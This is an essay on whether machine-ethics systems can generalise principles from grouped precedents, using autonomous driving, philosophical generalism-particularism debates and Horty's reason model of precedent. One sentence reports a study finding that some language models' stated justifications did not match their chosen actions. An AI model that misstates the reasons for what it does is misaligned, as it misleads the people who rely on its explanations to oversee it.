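# Generalising ethical principles from grouped precedents, tested on autonomous driving

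## The question and a worked road example

Case-based ethical reasoning settles a new moral problem by comparing it with problems that people have already judged. Common-law courts and many hospital ethics committees work in a similar way. Researchers in machine ethics, which studies how computer systems can make morally acceptable decisions, have tried to build systems that do the same. A designer supplies a set of judged cases, and the system works out which considerations take priority over others. A system can reproduce the supplied verdicts just by storing them, so the harder test is whether its priorities hold in a case that nobody has judged yet. Automated driving is a convenient domain for that test.

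A *precedent* is a situation that someone has already judged, stored with its verdict and sometimes the reason for it. A *scenario group* is a set of precedents that a designer has grouped because they share descriptive features such as weather or road surface. A *principle* is a general statement of which action is preferable, given the morally relevant features of the options. A *morally relevant feature* is one whose presence or degree can change which action is right.

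### One group and two new scenes

Suppose a scenario group holds twenty precedents. In each, it is raining, the road is wet, a pedestrian near a crosswalk is about to cross, and the verdict is to slow down and give way. A system could infer several rules from these cases. One is that a car should give way when it rains, another that it should do so when there is a crosswalk, and another that it should do so when a pedestrian is in view. A fourth is that it should give way to any unprotected person whose path is about to meet its own, because a collision would injure that person badly and waiting delays the car by a few seconds. Each rule fits all twenty cases, so the group alone is not enough to choose between them. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, describes the same problem in perception. An image classifier trained only on red apples may classify a green one as a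 pear, and a driving system whose training examples always include crosswalks may learn to respond to the crosswalk instead of the intended target.

On a dry night, a cyclist with priority is about to cross the car's lane at a junction. There is no rain, crosswalk or pedestrian, but the last of the four rules still applies, and the car should give way. This scene has little *surface similarity* (likeness in objects and setting) to the precedents, but a good deal of *structural similarity* (likeness in relations: who endangers whom, who has priority, what an action causes). A system that gives way to the cyclist because of that rule has achieved *transfer*, the correct use of a learned priority outside the group of precedents it was learned from. To test for transfer, a researcher can keep all the night-time cyclist scenes out of learning and use them only for the test, as a *held-out group*.

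In the opposite case, it is raining again and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb by the same crosswalk. This pedestrian is waiting for a bus, and an ambulance coming up behind the car needs the lane. Stopping to give way would delay the ambulance for someone who does not want to cross, so the car should clear the lane while watching the pedestrian. A camera would record nearly the same scene as in the precedents, but the person most exposed to harm is now the patient in the ambulance, whom the camera cannot see.

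The bus-stop scene changes both the pedestrian's intention and the presence of the ambulance, so a wrong answer would not show which change the system had missed. A *matched pair* is a stricter test because its two scenes are alike in almost everything except one morally relevant feature, which changes the right verdict. For example, a pair with no ambulance could show the pedestrian waiting to cross in one scene and waiting for a bus in the other. The car should give way in the first and drive on with care in the second. Another pair could keep the ambulance in both scenes and change only the pedestrian, who is now halfway across the road in one of them. There, the car has to let the pedestrian get clear before it does anything for the ambulance.

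The two pedestrians are hard to tell apart. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) reports that people who mean to cross often slow down, pause or stop at the crosswalk while they judge the distance and speed of oncoming vehicles. They briefly look like people who are waiting for something else. They also tend to read a low approach speed as a sign that the car is yielding, so a car that slows as a precaution for someone at a bus stop might prompt them to cross when they had not planned to.

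Some current driving data almost form matched pairs. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a project on improving driving data and driving models together, includes a scene in which a pedestrian crosses close ahead, beside a row of parked cars. Its "what if" questions cover the pedestrian turning back near the end of the crossing and someone else stepping out from behind a parked car. Both are sensible questions about hazards, but the answer to each is to keep yielding. Because the verdict never changes, a system that yielded to everything would get both right.

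### What the wet road changes

A short calculation shows why a good system should not learn to ignore the weather, even though the cyclist example may suggest that weather is a surface feature.

A car's stopping distance *s* is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it needs to brake. On a level road,

*s* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*gf*)

where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time, *g* the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and *f* the coefficient of friction between tyres and road. The braking term is the standard one in road engineering, and University of Idaho course material derives it in this form. Omni Calculator's *Stopping Distance Calculator* gives the friction values that usually accompany it, 0.7 for a dry road and between 0.3 and 0.4 for a wet one. Take a car at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, assume that it reacts in half a second, and put a person 25 m ahead.

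| Road | Before braking | Braking | Total | Speed on reaching the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (0.7) | 6.9 m | 14.0 m | 21.0 m | stops 4 m short |
| Wet (0.4) | 6.9 m | 24.6 m | 31.5 m | 26 km/h |
| Wet (0.3) | 6.9 m | 32.8 m | 39.7 m | 34 km/h |

The car travels 6.9 m during the reaction time, which leaves 18.1 m for braking. Each metre of braking reduces the square of its speed by 2*gf*. With *f* at 0.4, the square falls from 193 to 51 m²/s², so the impact speed is 7.2 m/s, or about 26 km/h.

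The rain raises the risk to the pedestrian and also removes an option, because a driver who brakes at 25 m can stop in time on the dry road but not on the wet one. To stop in time in the wet, the driver must already have slowed to just under 44 km/h. The same principle, not to expose a person to serious harm to save a few seconds, therefore requires different driving in the two conditions. Highway engineers apply the same caution when they design roads. AASHTO (1994), the design policy of the American association of state highway officials, bases its stopping distances on wet pavement because friction is lower there.

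Rain is still a poor feature if a system stores it as a yes or no. If the person is more than 31.5 m away, the car can stop in time on either a dry or a wet road, taking the wet road's friction coefficient as 0.4. If the person is closer than 21 m, the car hits them on both, but harder in the wet. Between those distances, whether the car hits them depends on the weather. The system needs to learn how friction, speed and distance combine.

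The driver's reaction time belongs in that combination too. Queensland Government's *Stopping distances on wet and dry roads* gives a stopping distance of 35 m for an average family car at 50 km/h in the dry, including 21 m travelled during a reaction time of about a second and a half. A human driver with a person 25 m ahead would have only 4 m left for braking and would hit that person at roughly 42 km/h even on a dry road. Verdicts that people formed about human drivers depend on human reaction times, so precedents collected from human driving may be wrong for a car that reacts three times as fast.

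### Why ordinary driving makes the better test

Driving suits this kind of research because many of its morally relevant features are measurable, as the stopping distances show, and because the same situations recur often enough to form groups. Design choices also have unusually wide effects. *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*, written for The Conversation by a philosopher who had worked with engineers at Stanford, points out that each one determines how all the cars with that software drive.

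Much of the public discussion has nonetheless concerned a rarer kind of case, the forced choice between deaths. These cases descend from the trolley problem, a thought experiment about a runaway trolley. The best-known collection of verdicts on them is the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a crashing car should spare. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) lists the common criticisms: there are usually more than two options, the outcomes are fixed in advance, the car has perfect information about its surroundings, and the premise is unrealistic. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, adds the technical objection that an automated car would not pick between two certain outcomes at a single moment. It will probably run on something like a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions when the true state of the road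 is uncertain. The car keeps a probability estimate of that state and repeatedly acts, observes the result and updates the estimate, aiming for the best expected total outcome over time.

As a test of learned driving priorities, trolley cases leave out the probabilities and the gradual choices of speed and distance that make up nearly all of driving. They still have some value. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* describes a debate between optimists and pessimists, in which the optimists rightly point out that some crashes will be unavoidable and that an automated car may have more control than a human driver over who is harmed. Trolley cases are also good at isolating a feature. In a nearly matched pair that Roff describes, an observer can save five people by diverting the trolley towards one person, or by pushing one person off a bridge into its path. The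 numbers are the same, yet most philosophers accept the first while many people, including most laypeople, reject the second.

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles and showed them an everyday conflict. A car was behind a cyclist riding at half its speed, and its passenger had a meeting to reach. The opposite lane was empty, but solid double yellow lines forbade crossing into it. Across the interviews, the researchers found thirteen kinds of reasons, including safety, legality, efficiency, comfort and fairness. The experts consistently put safety first but differed about the law. Several treated traffic rules as a moral baseline, and one would depart from a posted speed limit where keeping to it increased the risk.

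The same authors discuss a crosswalk with poor visibility. A car can slow down for a pedestrian who may not be there and delay everyone behind, or it can keep its speed and accept more risk. They contrast such conflicts with the usual safety benchmarks, in which avoiding a collision benefits everybody and the ethics is straightforward. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue that automated vehicles distribute risk among road users in regular traffic whether or not anyone designs them to, and that "hitting the brakes" does not avoid the question of who should bear it.

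These everyday cases also suit work with precedents, because a small change, such as an oncoming car, can reverse the verdict on passing the cyclist. A researcher can therefore build matched pairs from them without inventing a catastrophic scenario.

### Verdicts, reasons and rightness

Three questions about such a system are easy to confuse: whether it reproduces the verdicts, whether it finds the reasons for them, and whether the verdicts are right.

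Reproduction is the easiest to measure, since a researcher only has to count agreements. It is also the weakest evidence, because a rule about rain would match all twenty precedents. In research on language models, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes this gap using a distinction by Haas and colleagues between moral performance, the production of acceptable outputs, and moral competence, the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. A model can imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise most tests for highlighting a scenario's moral features in advance and checking only the model's verdict. They propose to score separately whether the model identifies the relevant features, how it weights them, what reasons it attaches to them, whether it reaches a coherent judgement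 and whether it notices missing information.

Researchers dispute how well current models find reasons. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found that frontier models, when asked to write out what a good analysis of a case should contain, included 83 to 89% of the considerations that human authors had listed. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 models, found that in some of them the stated justification did not match the chosen action. These findings are compatible, since a model can list the right considerations and still not act on them.

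In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving a model reasons changes its decision. They gave the cyclist scene to three versions of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that reads images as well as text. Without any stated reasons, all three stayed behind the cyclist in every run. When the researchers added the thirteen kinds of reasons, with physical safety first, the largest version overtook in 20 of 30 runs. It overtook in all 30 when they also told it to reason step by step. The smallest version never overtook when given only the reasons.

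Next the researchers took the largest version, added an oncoming car to the scene and varied the details. In their fitted statistical model, a longer time to collision raised the probability of overtaking from about 12% to 74%, and a vehicle waiting behind raised it to 35%. A passenger in a hurry lowered it to about 6%, which surprised the researchers. The largest effect came from the requested length of the explanation, which has no bearing on the road situation. Asking for a few sentences, instead of an explanation of any length, cut the probability to 0.2%. These are older models, and the researchers supplied the reasons, so the experiment tests whether a model responds to reasons, not whether it can extract them from precedents. It still shows that a decision can depend on relevant features and an irrelevant one at the same time.

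Agreement cannot establish that the verdicts are right. The *CARE-Drive* calibration counted overtaking as correct because a clear majority of experts had recommended it, although it meant crossing a double solid line. Someone who thinks the car should obey the line would score the same runs the opposite way. LaCroix makes the general point that scoring a system against average opinion in surveys measures only how closely it matches that opinion. Roff makes a similar point about learning, that somebody has to specify what counts as right before a system can be trained towards it.

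Human drivers sometimes reach verdicts that nobody should copy. The Conversation cites research in Portland which found that twice as many cars passed Black pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk as passed white ones, and that the Black pedestrians waited a third longer. A system that learned from those drivers could reproduce their decisions exactly, and even identify race as an influence on them, but it would still be following the wrong rule about when to give way.

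## Philosophical arguments about whether cases yield principles

Testing for transfer assumes that sound verdicts share something that a learner can pick up from old cases and apply to new ones. Moral philosophers disagree about whether they do. Generalists hold that principles are central to morality, and particularists deny this. There are also several intermediate views, on which cases yield something general but less than a complete set of rules.

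### Casuistry and the settled case

Casuistry resolves a hard case by comparing it with cases whose verdicts nobody disputes. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin tried to restore its reputation in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). In the 1970s both had worked with a United States commission on research with human subjects, whose members often agreed on what to do in a given kind of study but not on why. Their method begins with a paradigm, a case so clear that a simple maxim settles it. The casuist then orders other cases by how far they differ from the paradigm, and considers at each step whether the new circumstances weaken the maxim.

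In driving, the paradigm might be a pedestrian halfway across the road, in front of a car with ample room to stop. In a case slightly further from the paradigm, the pedestrian is still at the kerb but watching for a gap. Further still is the earlier scene in which the person is waiting for a bus and an ambulance needs the lane. There the casuist concludes that the car no longer has a reason to stop, without having stated a rule for the whole series. But cases can also differ from the paradigm by a red coat or a wet road, and someone has to know that the coat is irrelevant and that the water matters because it lengthens braking. Jonsen and Toulmin rely on experienced judgement for this, which a machine does not start with.

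A more general doubt is that it is unclear what makes two cases alike if they do not fall under one rule. The legal theorist Scott Brewer called people who deny any deductive step in analogy "mystics". In a 2013 article in *Topoi*, the philosopher Marcello Guarini answers that researchers in AI and law have long modelled similarity between cases, often without deducing verdicts from an exceptionless rule.

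### Ross on duties without a ranking

The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought that cases reveal moral principles, but only ones that other principles can outweigh. Brad Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism*, quotes the passage in which Ross compares moral learning with arithmetic. People see that two matches and two more make four, then that the same holds for balls on a wire, and by reflection they grasp that this is in the nature of two and two. In the same way, they see that there is a moral reason to keep this promise, then another one, and eventually that this holds for any promise. Ross called this step intuitive induction. It yields a list of *prima facie duties*, which count in favour of an action without always deciding what to do, and which include keeping promises, not harming others and making amends.

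Ross denied that these duties come in a fixed order. Hooker spells out such an order: never do A, never do B unless that is necessary to avoid A, never do C unless that is necessary to avoid A or B, and so on. It would settle every conflict between duties in advance. If it put traffic law above other people's time, the car behind the slow cyclist would follow for ten kilometres rather than cross the solid double lines, even with an empty lane beside it and a queue behind. If time ranked above law, the car could cross the lines to save one second. Neither order is credible, because it matters how much is at stake on each side. On Ross's view, the lines and the delay both count every time, and which prevails depends on details such as the length of the delay and how far ahead the car can see.

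If he is right, a system can learn from precedents whether each duty counts for or against an action, but it cannot learn a ranking of duties that holds everywhere. Formal models that derive priority orders from precedents must therefore limit the cases to which those orders apply. An outweighed duty also keeps some force. Someone who rightly breaks a promise in an emergency still owes an apology, and a car that rightly crosses the lines should get back behind them as soon as it safely can.

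Hooker accepts duties of this kind but doubts that knowledge of them begins with cases. Children hear that lying is bad before they judge particular lies. He grants that a person can accept that a promise counts in one case without accepting that promises always count, but can't consistently accept the general claim and deny the particular one. Even so, people may know the particular claim best by deducing it from the general one. If they do, a designer could supply the duties from the start and use precedents only to learn how they weigh against each other.

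### Dancy on reasons that change direction

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argues that context can change even whether a consideration counts for or against an act, a view he calls holism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Its humour can be a reason to make it, but if the remark is also offensive, the humour may be no reason at all, rather than a reason that is outweighed. A receptive audience is an enabler, a condition that lets the humour count, and a needlessly gloomy mood may strengthen the reason to make the remark.

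Dancy supports this view by arguing that reasons for action work like reasons for belief. Seeing something red is normally a reason to believe that it is red. For someone who believes they have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same experience is a reason to believe that it is blue. Hooker replies that the full reason for the belief may include the normal conditions, which people do not bother to mention. He also thinks belief is a poor guide to action, because an outweighed reason for action leaves something behind, such as the need to apologise, while an outweighed reason for belief arguably does not.

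Slowing down near a pedestrian usually counts in favour of what a car does, but it can count against it if the person is waiting for a bus and may take it as an invitation to cross. This reason seems to change direction. Hooker answers examples of this type by looking at why the reason matters. The fact that a place will be empty can be a reason to go there in sunshine and to stay away at night, but in both cases what matters is benefit or harm to the visitor, and these always count the same way. Slowing down is likewise good or bad because of its effect on the risk of injury.

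A case where a police officer waves traffic across the double lines to get around a crash is harder for the generalist. With the cyclist, the car had a reason to stay behind the lines and perhaps a better reason to cross. With the officer there, the lines seem to give the car no reason to stay. A researcher could test this by reducing the benefit of crossing almost to zero. If the lines still give the car a reason to stay, it should not cross, but if they don't, even a tiny benefit justifies crossing.

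A generalist can account for the officer by adding an exception to the duty, so that it becomes "respect lane markings unless someone with authority directs otherwise". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes the same kind of revision for killing, where the principle becomes "killing is wrong except in self-defence". Particularists reply that even when the revised principle gives the correct verdict, the verdict is correct because of the features of the particular case. Testing verdicts could not settle this dispute, since both sides predict the same ones.

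Rewriting a principle can also make it trivial. The handbook chapter *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* points out that "murder is always wrong" is trivial if murder means wrongful killing. "Always drive with due care" is equally trivial if due care means the care that a driver ought to take. The rule about lane markings avoids this problem because a car can recognise an officer's signal without first deciding what is right.

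According to the philosopher N. Jackson (2016), Dancy still uses cases as reminders that supply a checklist of features which might matter. Jackson finds this unsatisfactory because reviewing cases can also bring people to a new moral appreciation. A checklist would also be of limited use to a car, since it would include ambulances as something to look out for but not specify how to respond to them.

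Holism does not by itself rule out principles, because rules may govern when a consideration changes direction, counting for an action in one case and against it in another. In their Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge give Kant as an example. On their reading, a person's happiness counts in favour of an action when pursuing that happiness is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise does not count at all. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on what moral properties are. If goodness were identical to non-malicious pleasure, for example, the principle linking them would not be an accident. A designer can leave that question open. A system can handle one change of direction by representing "slowing counts in favour unless the pedestrian would take it as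 a signal to cross", and this approach runs into difficulty only if the list of such conditions has no end.

### The pattern argument

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that there must be something to learn from cases. They start from the way people's verdicts on an act change with its description. Someone who hears that an act broke a promise judges it wrong. The person judges it right after hearing that breaking the promise saved a life, then wrong again after hearing that it cost many more lives.

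The argument then appeals to supervenience, the claim that two acts cannot differ morally without also differing in some descriptive way. A full description of an act therefore fixes its moral status. People learn words such as "right" from a finite number of examples, then apply them competently to new acts. If right acts had no descriptive features in common, the examples would give no guidance about the next act, and nobody could have learned the word.

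Suppose a learner driver sees the twenty rainy precedents and then gives way to the cyclist. She could have got that right by luck. If she also gives way to a wheelchair user and a child on a scooter, and drives on past the person at the bus stop, she is responding to something the right verdicts share. The pattern need not be simple, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith are prepared to accept that some features count for an action in one case and against it in another.

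Particularists do not accept that cases yield principles. Tsu's *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) defends the claim that right acts are "shapeless", meaning that no descriptive pattern unites them, and finds no compelling argument against it. His *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?* offers a limited defence of particularism about moral perception. John McDowell compares moral knowledge to perception. In his view, a person with the right upbringing and experience sees what a situation calls for without applying a universal principle. McKeever and Ridge observe that people also "just see" that a sentence is ungrammatical, even though grammar may have rules.

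Even if the pattern argument succeeds, the pattern could be too complicated for a designer, or anyone else, to write down. Guarini calls a list of conditions "surveyable" if it is short enough to serve as a premise in practical reasoning, and the pattern argument does not guarantee that the conditions for giving way are surveyable.

### Principles for new situations and for strangers

McKeever and Ridge offer their own argument for principles, which allows reasons to be holistic. They argue that to know a particular act is wrong, a person needs at least a default principle, meaning a principle that a certain feature gives a reason, other things being equal. Practical wisdom requires more, because a wise person judges reliably across the full range of new circumstances. They think this is possible only if finitely many considerations can be reasons, and finitely many enablers and defeaters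 act on them in regular ways. Practical wisdom would then presuppose a full set of exceptionless principles.

Their critics say that this assumes too much wisdom. Mark Schroeder argues that more modest forms of moral wisdom need no exceptionless principles, and that people gain knowledge in other fields without them. Others describe moral wisdom as a skill that ranges widely but can fail in utterly novel circumstances. That seems a fair description of people, but it is less reassuring about cars, because a large fleet will sooner or later meet circumstances that nobody anticipated.

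Hooker defends principles by asking whom a stranger could trust. Patty and Gerry each offer a farmer the same deal: help with my harvest now, and I will help with yours next month. Neither the law nor concern for reputation will make them keep their word. Gerry believes that breaking a promise always counts against an action, though danger to the life or limb of someone close to him could outweigh it. Patty is a consistent particularist, so any fact might lead her to give the promise no weight when the time comes. Hooker thinks it is clear that the farmer should choose Gerry.

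A particularist could answer that good judgement can make a person dependable without principles. Hooker admits that some of his most dependable friends call themselves particularists, but he suspects that they do not live by the theory. A particularist could also answer that a view can be true even if it would be bad for trust. Hooker partly allows for this. He says that someone who never broke a promise would be more trustworthy than Gerry but mistaken about morality, so he uses trust only to choose between views that are otherwise equally plausible.

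The argument is stronger for cars than for farmers. A pedestrian is nearly always dealing with a stranger and has only a second or two to decide whether to step out. If any detail of the scene could change what the car does, pedestrians would find it hard to cross in front of it, even if each of its decisions were defensible. This is a good reason to build cars that follow stable principles, but it does not show that morality consists of such principles.

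### Guarini's networks

Dancy also answered the pattern argument by suggesting that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules. Guarini tested this with his Moral Case Classifier, a small network with eight input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units that serve as working memory, and one output. In each case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. There are six possible motives and eight possible consequences. The network receives each case one phrase at a time, and Guarini trained it to output 1 for a permissible action and −1 for an impermissible one. It learned faster when it also had to classify cases it had only partly received.

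He trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. In 33 of the test cases, someone killed to get free of an imposed burden, and the network classified all 33 as impermissible. In another 33, someone allowed a death for the same purpose, and the network classified them all as permissible. The training set included four cases of each kind, with the same verdicts. The second kind follows an example by Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which a person wakes up connected to a violinist who will die without the use of that person's kidneys. The network also classified a bare killing as impermissible, although its training set contained none. When Guarini replaced the verb with a blank input that had not appeared in training, leaving only the freedom from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible.

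Guarini then looked at how the network represented the cases internally. The values of the 24 hidden units place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space. To measure how far a case lies from a group of cases, he used the Mahalanobis distance,

*D*(**x**) = √[(**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **S**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)]

where **x** is the case, **μ** the mean of the group and **S** its covariance matrix. A given gap counts for less in a direction in which the group itself is spread out. By this measure, a case of killing to escape a burden lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, even though the network's output was "impermissible".

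He explains the mismatch by treating the two features as separate contributions. In the hidden layer, killing counts towards "impermissible" and escaping a burden counts more strongly towards "permissible". In the output layer, each feature counts in the same direction as before but by a different amount, so killing outweighs escaping a burden. He argues that if killing-to-escape-a-burden counted only as an indivisible whole, its position among the permissible cases would be a mystery. Other features also behaved like separate contributions. Cases involving self-defence or the relief of extreme suffering were generally positioned towards the permissible side, and cases involving revenge towards the impermissible side.

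Guarini concludes that it is useful to describe the network as having learned contributory standards, under which a feature always counts the same way, for or against an act, but with varying strength. The network was never given these standards, and they are only implicit in its connection weights. A network can therefore learn without explicit principles and still acquire something closer to Ross's duties than to Dancy's holism. In a related article, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he questions whether Dancy's view can explain why similarity between cases comes in degrees.

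Guarini grants that a different distance measure might give different similarities, but for driving, his choice of vocabulary is a bigger limitation. He chose the phrases for their moral interest, so the training cases contained no irrelevant details, such as rain or crosswalks, for the network to learn to ignore. The test cases recombined familiar phrases, and both kinds of burden case had appeared in training, so neither was a held-out group. The result shows transfer to new combinations of known features, but the night-time cyclist would require transfer to a new kind of road user.

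A further difficulty is distinguishing roles. A car that drives at a cyclist and a cyclist who swerves into a car involve the same two objects in different roles. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) revives an old doubt about whether networks can handle such differences. Anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary, but a system that works purely by association needs further resources to do so. Guarini's network classified a killing with no further details as impermissible whether Jack or Jill was the killer, but this doesn't test whether it can distinguish their roles, because the right answer is the same either way.

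### From what people judge to what is right

Kim and colleagues also raise an objection that would apply even to a network with perfect transfer. No valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what someone ought to do. Data about what people do or approve of are facts, so they cannot by themselves establish what is right. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned from Twitter users and repeated the racism in their messages. A designer can make the argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to share human values, but that premise needs its own defence.

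Selecting the data carefully does not avoid the problem. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, discusses a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep right by watching pedestrians. It might have learned to jostle if it had watched a crowded New York street. Whoever chose the well-behaved pedestrians had already applied an ethical standard. Leaving race out of the scenarios in the Moral Machine survey was also an ethical choice. Relying on experts does not avoid the problem either, since studies have found professional ethicists about as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as anyone else. This matters for GenEth, which learned a driving principle from ethicists' verdicts.

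Kim and colleagues want ethical theory to supply the principles and observation to supply the facts for applying them. Their generalisation principle concerns an agent's plan, *C*(*a*) ⇒ₐ *A*(*a*), which means that agent *a* takes the reasons *C* to justify the action *A*. The plan is acceptable only if

◇ₐ *P*( ∀*x* (*C*(*x*) ⇒ₓ *A*(*x*)) ∧ *C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*) )

Here *P* means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that". In words, the agent must be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while the agent's own reasons still held and the agent acted on them. A thief who steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it fails the test, because if everyone did the same, shops would tighten security and he could not get away with it. An ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip just to save time fails if motorists would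 start to ignore sirens once all ambulance drivers did the same. Whether they would is a factual question, which surveys and machine learning can help answer.

The principle rules out some bad driving plans but not others. Suppose a car takes the hard shoulder because it is empty and therefore quicker. If every driver with that reason did so, the shoulder would not be empty, so the principle rules out the plan. Now suppose a car refuses to slow for pedestrians because this saves time and they will step back. Pedestrians would still step back if every car did this, so the principle allows the plan. To forbid it, Kim and colleagues could use their principle of respect for autonomy, which rules out plans that conflict with other people's ethical plans, such as crossing the road. They also require an agent to maximise utility among the actions that the other two principles allow, and they do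 not claim that the three principles are exhaustive.

The autonomy principle has trouble with risk because it considers only whether a harmless outcome is possible, not how likely it is. In their example, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another car follows close behind. The driver in front must brake, because braking could leave the following driver unhurt, however improbable that is, whereas the pedestrian cannot be safe if the driver doesn't brake. This verdict is plausible, but it would be the same whether the following driver was likely to walk away or likely to die, and much of the ethics of driving depends on that difference.

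The generalisation principle also requires a correct description of the agent's reasons. Kim and colleagues say that the thief's plan should mention an item in a shop, not a watch, because the justification does not depend on the item being a watch. Likewise, a designer testing a car's plan for giving way must know whether the reason is the crosswalk or the exposed person, and the twenty precedents left that question open.

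A good reply to the objection is that "the car ought to give way" is already a claim about what ought to happen, so a principle inferred from many such expert verdicts does not come from facts alone. The step from fact to "ought" comes earlier, when we infer "the car ought to give way" from "this expert judges that the car ought to give way". The judgement is evidence for the claim, but it can be wrong. Ross took this view when he called the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people the data of ethics, just as sense-perceptions are the data of natural science.

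Kim and colleagues considered two versions of this reply in 2019. They argue that if it means experts are usually right, nobody can check the claim without independent principles, and experts often disagree. If it means that people intuit moral properties directly, as Ross thought, they object that such properties are mysterious. The demand for an independent check also applies to their own approach. They do not set out to defend their principles in detail, and they introduce the generalisation principle with an example of theft that readers already think is wrong. Most readers would have doubted the principle if it had permitted the theft. People can revise their principles and their judgements about cases in light of each other, a method that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Those who learn from verdicts can do this too, by storing the expert's reason with each verdict, looking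 into disagreements, and dropping a verdict that conflicts with a well-supported principle.

This reply covers only considered verdicts, and the Portland drivers who passed Black pedestrians were not giving one. Their behaviour is evidence of what is right only if one assumes that drivers behave as they should. Experts can also share a mistake. If all the ethicists a designer consults drive to work and undervalue pedestrians' time, their verdicts will agree with one another and with the principle a system derives from them.

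## Formal models of how a precedent binds a new case

Storing an expert's reason along with the verdict does not determine which new cases the verdict applies to. Common-law courts have the same problem, since they must follow earlier decisions but remain free to respond to new circumstances. John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, remarks in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011) that law students master arguing from precedent fairly easily, while theorists have struggled to state the logic behind it. He offers such a logic, usually called the reason model.

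### Reasons and the priority order

The model describes a situation by its *factors*, features that each favour one of two outcomes. For example, when a car approaches a crosswalk, a pedestrian on the crosswalk (*p*₁) and poor visibility (*p*₂) favour giving way, while a green signal for the car (*q*₁) and a vehicle close behind (*q*₂) favour proceeding. A precedent consists of the factors present, the outcome, and the reason for the outcome, which is one or more of the present factors that favour it.

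On this model, a decision establishes that its reason outweighs all the losing side's factors in that case. Let *U* be the reason and *L* the set of losing factors. For any set *V* of factors on the losing side and any set *W* on the winning side, the precedent gives *W* priority over *V*, written *V* < *W*, when

*V* ⊆ *L* and *U* ⊆ *W*

So the reason also outweighs any subset of the factors it defeated, and adding factors to the winning side never weakens it. The priority order of a collection of precedents contains every comparison they establish. The collection is inconsistent if this order contains both *V* < *W* and *W* < *V* for some sets *V* and *W*.

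Someone deciding a new case may choose any outcome and reason that keep the collection of precedents consistent. If only one outcome does, they must choose it. In practice, this means a new case must have the same outcome as a precedent if that precedent's reason is present again and every opposing factor in the new case was already outweighed in the precedent.

Suppose a car with a green signal (*q*₁) met a pedestrian on the crosswalk (*p*₁) in fog (*p*₂), and the verdict was to give way. If the reason was the pedestrian alone, the precedent establishes {*q*₁} < {*p*₁}, meaning that the pedestrian outweighs the green signal. On a clear day, with factors {*p*₁, *q*₁}, the car must also give way, because proceeding would reverse that priority and contradict the precedent.

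If the reason was *p*₁ and *p*₂ together, the precedent establishes only {*q*₁} < {*p*₁, *p*₂}. Proceeding on the clear day would add {*p*₁} < {*q*₁}, which is consistent with the first comparison. A green signal would then outweigh a pedestrian in good visibility but not a pedestrian in fog. The precedent allows this, although it is a bad way to drive.

If a vehicle is close behind the car in the original fog, the factors are {*p*₁, *p*₂, *q*₁, *q*₂}. The precedent does not force an outcome under either reading, because nobody has yet weighed *q*₂ against anything.

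| New case | Reason was *p*₁ | Reason was *p*₁ and *p*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, green signal | must give way | open |
| Pedestrian, fog, green signal | must give way | must give way |
| Fog, green signal | open | open |
| Pedestrian, vehicle behind | open | open |
| Pedestrian, fog, green signal, vehicle behind | open | open |

On the first reading, the precedent's reach depends on its stated reason and the opposing factors that reason has already outweighed, not on how alike the scenes are. The precedent therefore decides the clear-day scene and leaves the last, foggy scene open, even though the foggy scene probably looks more like the precedent, which also has fog.

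The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes following a precedent because the new case is the same from following it by analogy because the new case is similar. It also discusses when two cases count as the same. In the reason model, the two checks determine this.

They also show how much information a data set loses by recording verdicts without reasons. Horty's older result model uses only a precedent's factors and outcome. Under this model, a precedent binds a new case only if the new case has all the winning side's factors and no new opposing ones. This is the same as treating every winning factor as part of the reason, as in the right-hand column of the table. Four factors yield nine combinations with at least one factor on each side. The foggy precedent settles two of these combinations if the reason was the pedestrian alone, but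 only its own combination under the result model.

### Distinguishing a precedent

*Distinguishing* means declining to follow a precedent because the new case has a relevant difference. The reason model limits which differences justify this. When a vehicle is close behind in the fog, a judge may let the car proceed, but the stated reason has to include that vehicle. Citing only the green signal would imply that the signal outweighs a pedestrian in fog, which contradicts the precedent.

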